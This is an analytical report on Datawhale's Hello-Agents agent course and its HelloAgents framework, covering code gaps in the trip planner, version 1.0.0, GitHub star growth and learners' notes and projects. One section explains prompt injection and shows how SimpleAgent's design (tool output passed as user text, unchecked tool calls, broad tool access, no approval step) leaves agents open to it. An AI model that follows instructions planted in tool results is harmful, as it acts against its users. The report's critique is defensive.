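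Datawhale introduces the Chapter 13 trip planner as "not just a technical demonstration, but a truly useful application". It later added a supplement by Wang Yufei of Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications on post-training the planner (training its model further). Datawhale sums up the supplement as "turning a trip-planner demo into a usable planner", which more accurately describes the application at the end of Chapter 13 as a demo.

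The chapter's code has several gaps. The user in the example wants historical sights, but the agent searches only for "attraction". The planner has to include three meals a day, but no agent looks up restaurants. It must also take distances into account, but it can't use Amap's route planning. The weather search leaves out the travel dates and covers only the next few days, so the planner would have to make up a forecast for a trip next month. The final check misses most of this because it tests only the plan's format. A missing ticket price counts as zero, an unreadable temperature becomes 0°C, and a plan with no days would pass.

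In *DeepTravel*, Ning, Liu and colleagues (2025) criticised other travel planners for relying on handwritten prompts and fixed workflows, which make them less flexible. They proposed using reinforcement learning to train an agent on the whole planning task. Such training might teach a planner to notice a missing fact and look it up, but the planner would first need the tools to do so, because training can't give a model today's ticket prices.

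The other two case studies are a research agent that searches the web, takes notes and shows its progress, and a game in which agents populate a simulated town.

### Version 1.0.0 and the learning edition

By early 2026, learners were complaining that changes to the HelloAgents framework had stopped the tutorial's code from running. Datawhale had criticised commercial frameworks for the same fault. On 13 February, the developers froze version 0.2.9 as a "learning edition", which will get only bug fixes and security updates, and made it the basis for all the tutorials. They also promised that code written for it would run on the development version.

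Eight days later, on 21 February, they released version 1.0.0, in which tools return a structured object instead of plain text. The object records whether the tool succeeded, partly succeeded or failed. The framework wraps ordinary functions so they still work, but people who wrote their own tool classes have to change them. A separate learning edition therefore still makes sense. It is also simpler to study, because beginners need few of version 1.0.0's sixteen major features to understand how an agent works.

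The developers call the new version "production-grade". All its agents use function calling, so the program no longer has to search for tool calls in the model's prose. The framework saves a session if the program crashes or the user interrupts it, and can resume the session later. A main agent can pass part of a task to a sub-agent, which has its own context and can use a cheaper model. The framework logs each run in two files, one for software and one for people, with keys removed.

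HelloAgents' developers report that function calling raised the share of tool calls the framework could read from 85–90% to over 99%. An improvement is plausible, given how easily the older patterns break, but the developers describe no test and don't say which models or tasks they used. They also describe no test for their claim of 85% lower token costs, which applies only to agents that use "skills", files of specialist instructions. The agent now loads these files only when it needs them, which cuts 40,000 tokens to 6,000. The numbers look more like a worked example than a measurement, since twenty skills of 2,000 tokens make 40,000, while twenty summaries of 100 tokens plus two full skills make 6,000.

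Another claim is that switching off a tool after three failures in a row saves 97% of token costs compared with retrying forever.

### Prompt injection, permissions and approval

Datawhale says little about agents doing harm. It mentions "customized security strategies" as a reason for companies to build their own frameworks, but no chapter or supplement in the course has "security" in its title.

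Prompt injection is a well-known danger in which an agent reads text that contains instructions, for instance on a web page, and the model follows them. Datawhale doesn't mention it when explaining how SimpleAgent calls tools or how the travel assistant connects to Amap. SimpleAgent's design makes the danger worse because it passes tool results to the model in the user's role, although the Message class has a separate role for tools. Text from a web page therefore looks like a request from the user. SimpleAgent also runs any tool call that appears in the model's reply, even one the model is only quoting.

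Tool permissions are loose as well. Each search agent in the travel assistant gets all 16 Amap tools, though it needs only one. This poses little risk when looking up hotels, and the user sees the plan before acting on it. But HelloAgents connects to servers for files, databases and GitHub in the same way, and it automatically picks up any GitHub access token it finds in the computer's settings. To protect privacy, another Datawhale tutorial runs the travel assistant with a model on the user's own computer. Preferences and budget stay there, but the destination still has to go to Amap.

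The automatic summary of Datawhale's code shows a calculator that runs whatever the model writes as Python, so a malicious expression could do far more than arithmetic. The summary may be wrong about this, because it also shows the Plan-and-Solve program running the model's output as Python, while the code in the printed chapter reads the plan safely.

Neither SimpleAgent nor the travel assistant waits for a person's approval before running a tool. The tracking feature in version 0.2.8 can't add an approval step, because it notifies the programmer's code only after the tool has finished. Version 1.0.0 can restrict a sub-agent to read-only tools and backs up files automatically, but approval isn't among its sixteen features, and the learning edition is closed to new features. Learners who want to let an agent change their files would have to write the approval step themselves, between the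 line that finds a tool call and the line that runs it.

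## Growth on GitHub and what learners did with the course, December 2025 to November 2026

The framework code for Chapter 14 was out by the end of October 2025, but the course didn't reach GitHub's trending lists until December. GitHub publishes these lists daily, one for all programming languages and others for single languages such as Python. Hello-Agents first appeared on 10 December, at the top of the Python list, and was top again on 12 December. Its highest rank on the list for all languages was third, on 13 December.

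Star History, which records these ranks, offers Datawhale a "Repository of the Day" badge with a number one on it. That number is the course's rank in the Python list, not across all of GitHub. The ranks are approximate. On 10 May 2026 the course was fourth across all languages and sixth in Python, which couldn't happen if both lists came from the same ranking at the same moment.

### Stars, forks and contributors

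The repository's star history can be reconstructed from dated counts. The April and early June figures come from wdndev (2026), which copies GitHub's trending lists with each project's star count. The 18 June count comes from Ecosyste.ms, and the July count comes from Datawhale's GitHub page.

| Date | Stars | Stars per day since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 3 January 2026 | 13,925 | 118 (since 7 September 2025) |
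| 7 February | 19,751 | 166 |
| 8 March | 25,853 | 210 |
| 17 April | 37,564 | 293 |
| 5 June | 56,496 | 386 |
| 18 June | 60,220 | 286 |
| About 10 July | 65,486 | 239 |
| 9 November | About 86,500 | 172 |

Datawhale's repository grew fastest in spring, gaining 12,648 stars (about 422 a day) over 30 days that fell mostly in May. By November it was gaining 834 a week, or 119 a day, almost exactly its average for the first four months. It still ranked 192nd among all GitHub repositories on Star History.

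Forks kept pace with stars, going from one for every nine stars in March to one for every eight in November, when there were about 10,800 forks. Making a fork takes a click or two. Some people fork a course to keep their own answers beside its code, others to prepare a correction, and many probably never open the copy again. In June, when the repository had over 60,000 stars, only 185 people were watching it, which means they had set GitHub to notify them of activity there.

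The framework has a separate repository, which is far less popular. beam's *jjyaoao/HelloAgents*, a profile on a site that tracks AI tools, lists about 3,100 stars, 704 forks and 13 contributors. These counts are a poor measure of how many learners use the framework, because they can install it with a single command without visiting its page.

The course had 123 contributors by November. GitHub counts someone who corrected a typo the same way as someone who wrote a chapter, so the number is a better measure of how many people took part than of how much they did.

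### Possible reasons for the growth

Datawhale already had a large following, which must have helped. But in July, when Hello-Agents was ten months old, it had about twice as many stars as Datawhale's next most popular repositories, happy-llm (32,000) and self-llm, a guide to running and fine-tuning open models (31,200). The companion to the machine-learning textbook had 25,900.

High interest in agents is another possible explanation for the growth. But Datawhale's name and a popular subject don't guarantee tens of thousands of stars. Datawhale's deepagents-in-action, a course on building agents with LangChain and LangGraph, had 1,138 stars in July, though it may be much newer. Hello-Agents also covers much more than one family of frameworks, and people tend to bookmark long free courses for later.

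The trending lists probably contributed to the growth as well as recording it, because they show projects that are gaining stars quickly to more people. Hello-Agents was on at least one of the lists on 35 days, more than half of them in three unbroken runs: six days from 10 December, seven from 24 February and six from 8 May. From mid-July to mid-October it appeared on only seven days. This may have contributed to the slowdown, but interest could also have fallen for some other reason.

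The dates alone don't show what caused either run. The February run began three days after version 1.0.0 of the framework came out, so the release may have attracted attention. It also began a week after Chinese New Year, when many people were returning to work or study. The December run didn't coincide with a release, since the developers released nothing between late October and mid-February. Data on where visitors came from would help explain the growth more than another star count would.

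News coverage doesn't seem to have played much part, but bloggers did write about the course. In English, for example, WonderLab's *One Open Source Project a Day (61)* described it as a "systematic educational engineering project", in contrast to products that people can plug in and use.

### Notes, code and exercise answers

Some learners published their work, but they are probably keener than most. Datawhale also runs a reader group, and much of the ordinary discussion among Chinese learners may take place there, out of public view.

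0xPabloxx kept notes on the first chapter and put their own code in a copy of the repository. Running the travel assistant in a debugger let them see how the instructions made the model divide up the task, and how the program sent the history back to the model so that it had a record of its earlier steps. They also noticed that the code finds tool names by searching the model's text instead of using function calling.

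A learner who has watched the history grow in a debugger has good reason to doubt that the model remembers the first round by itself. Datawhale hoped for this kind of understanding when it complained of learners "knowing how but not knowing why".

0xPabloxx then tried to connect the agent with reinforcement learning, which the course doesn't reach until Chapter 11. In their notes, the state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and an action is the choice of the next token. That is a standard way to describe training a language model. For the travel assistant, however, treating a whole tool call as one action is usually more helpful, because the program runs nothing until the call is complete, and the weather it returns is new information from outside the model. 0xPabloxx doesn't discuss this second level, but writes that everyone learning about agents needs to work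 out how the older concepts apply.

Another learner, 彭, saved code for Chapters 4, 7, 8, 9 and 10 in *hello-agent-learn*, in six commits (saved sets of changes). The repository has a folder of memory data, so they probably ran the memory programs rather than just copying them out. It has nothing for Chapters 5 and 6, which cover other people's platforms and frameworks. The latest commit is for Chapter 10, just before readers start training models. 彭 may have stopped there, continued on another computer or read the rest without saving any code, so the repository doesn't show whether they finished the course.

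matrixcloud's posted answers to the Chapter 4 exercises are more revealing because they include some independent design. One exercise asks what happens when an agent has a large number of tools. matrixcloud pointed out that the tool descriptions could fill the model's context or make it lose track of the request, and proposed a two-level index. The model would first choose a category, such as calculation or data, and only then load the tools it needed. Version 1.0.0 of the framework loads its skill files in a similar way.

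For Plan-and-Solve, matrixcloud suggested storing the plan as a graph, so that an agent that fails at a step can return to the last successful one and try another route. This would fix the pattern's main weakness for calculations or searches. It would work less well for booking a business trip, because returning to an earlier step doesn't undo purchases such as train tickets.

matrixcloud also chose Reflection for a smart-home assistant. If someone turned on the bedroom light at ten each night and then set the air conditioning to 25 degrees, the agent would notice the habit and propose a new rule, and a separate layer would carry it out. Reflection suits the occasional revision of the rules, but most of the assistant's work would be in that separate layer, which has to check the state of each device and operate it.

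Several parts of the exercises are still marked "TODO". Two of them ask the reader to change a prompt, run the program again and compare the results. One gives Reflection's strict reviewer a different role, and the other adds worked examples to a prompt. matrixcloud had many design ideas but hadn't posted these experiments, which might have tested some of them. Unfinished exercises are weak evidence of what a learner can do, but good written answers don't show that a learner can build a working agent.

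### What learners complained about

Those answers drew little discussion. Of the five replies to Datawhale's board, two are just the number 1 and one praises the writing. Another asks where to find the code for a Flask app (Flask is a Python library for building websites) and how to run the code-maintenance assistant. The last complains that Smithery, a site for sharing MCP servers, was impossible to use. The last two replies seem unrelated to Chapter 4, and nobody answered them.

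Datawhale couldn't have repaired Smithery, which it doesn't own, but a course that depends on outside sites needs regular checks. The missing Flask code is a more ordinary fault in teaching material. A beginner can't easily tell whether a file is missing, in another folder, or left for them to write.

The HelloAgents developers quote three of the complaints that led to the frozen learning edition, all anonymously. One learner had just mastered a feature when an update changed it. Another asked for a stable version to study the whole tutorial in peace. The wording may not be exact, but the developers probably wouldn't have frozen a version if the complaints had been rare or trivial. The complaints also show that some people were running the code and had got far enough for the changes to affect them.

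Contributors have also added supplements to the course. One explains how to set up a computer for the exercises, one answers common questions, and one shows click by click how to create an agent in Dify. Datawhale asks only for basic Python, but learners evidently also needed help with installation and the platforms.

### A version for Node.js

One programmer rebuilt the HelloAgents framework in another language. *从零构建你的 AI Agent 框架*, an article on the Chinese developer site Juejin, presents this version for Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a web browser. The new version has the same four types of agent as Chapter 7 and similar classes for messages, models and tools, and it calls the model without third-party libraries.

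The programmer didn't merely translate the Python. Their Plan-and-Solve agent makes an extra call at the end to combine the results, where Datawhale's returns whatever the last step produced. They also reused the problem about the apples, but with a better plan: work out Tuesday's sales, then Wednesday's, then the total. No answers appear in the plan, so the executor would have to do the arithmetic. (The plan is a comment in the code, so it may be what the programmer expected and not the output of a run.)

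The printed JavaScript code has a bug that the Python version avoids. The weather tool fetches data from a website, so it immediately returns a placeholder, called a promise, and the program has to wait for the real result. The ReAct agent doesn't wait, so in the article's example, which asks for the weather in Beijing and then a calculation, the model would receive the text "[object Promise]" instead of the weather.

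Two weaknesses closely resemble ones in Datawhale's code. The Reflection agent stops if the reviewer's reply contains "SATISFIED" in capitals, so "UNSATISFIED" would also stop it. The calculator's comments describe its method as safe, but the code runs the model's expression as JavaScript after replacing some function names.

The full repository may differ from the code in the article, but the article's code suggests that the programmer understood how the framework fits together well enough to rebuild it, and hadn't tested every example. This is probably a common stage in learning to build agents. Running the weather example once and printing the raw observation would have revealed the missing wait.

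### Final projects and supplements

The assignment in Chapter 16 of Hello-Agents, *Graduation Project*, is for learners to build their own multi-agent application and share it with the community. Datawhale keeps a folder in the repository for these projects. A submitted project is a better sign of serious work than a star, but the number of projects wouldn't show how many people finished the course, because an experienced developer could submit one without reading all sixteen chapters, and a learner who read them all might keep their project private or not build one.

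People can also propose changes to the text or write a supplement. In the same 30 days in which the repository gained 12,648 stars, they submitted 46 pull requests (proposed changes) and opened 33 issues (fault reports or suggestions). By about 10 July, 72 pull requests and 72 issues were still open, so contributors could face a wait. Activity may have slowed later in the year, since nobody pushed a change to the repository in the week to 9 November.

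Datawhale lists thirteen numbered supplements. Zhou Aojie of Xi'an Jiaotong University added material on choosing what text the model sees, Yin Xin of Zhejiang University wrote about agents that improve themselves, and Zhang Chenxu of Imperial College London wrote the guide to Dify. Other contributors work in industry, including Wang Dapeng, a senior developer who covered how to write good skills, and Pranav Janakiraman of TinyFish, who wrote about agents that use websites. Several of these subjects go beyond the original chapters, so the supplements keep the course more up to date than its core authors might have alone.

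The university names identify individual contributors, who may have found the course by themselves, so they don't mean that any of those universities teaches it. Datawhale usually teaches through group study, which would be a better source of numbers, but its introduction to Hello-Agents includes no enrolment or completion figures.

The first supplement is a collection of interview questions for jobs working on agents, with separate answers. Datawhale also advertises interview preparation as a benefit of the course. This suggests that some readers wanted a job as well as an understanding of how agents work, though it doesn't show whether anyone got one. The PDF's watermark against resale is weaker evidence of demand. Datawhale evidently thought some people would pay for a free course, but doesn't say how many copies anyone sold.

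Perhaps the most visible influence on the project came from You Yihui of Nanjing University of Information Science and Technology, who built a coding agent called MyCodeAgent and wrote a supplement on the mistakes and practical lessons from the work. The framework's developers then credited MyCodeAgent, in the notes for version 1.0.0, with inspiring part of the implementation.

They don't say which part, but the new version has several features that a coding agent needs, including tools that detect when a file has changed since the agent last read it, and a task list that allows only one task in progress at a time. You's experience may have influenced some of these. It is also unclear how much You learned from the course, since Datawhale describes You only as an individual developer, who might already have known how to build agents.
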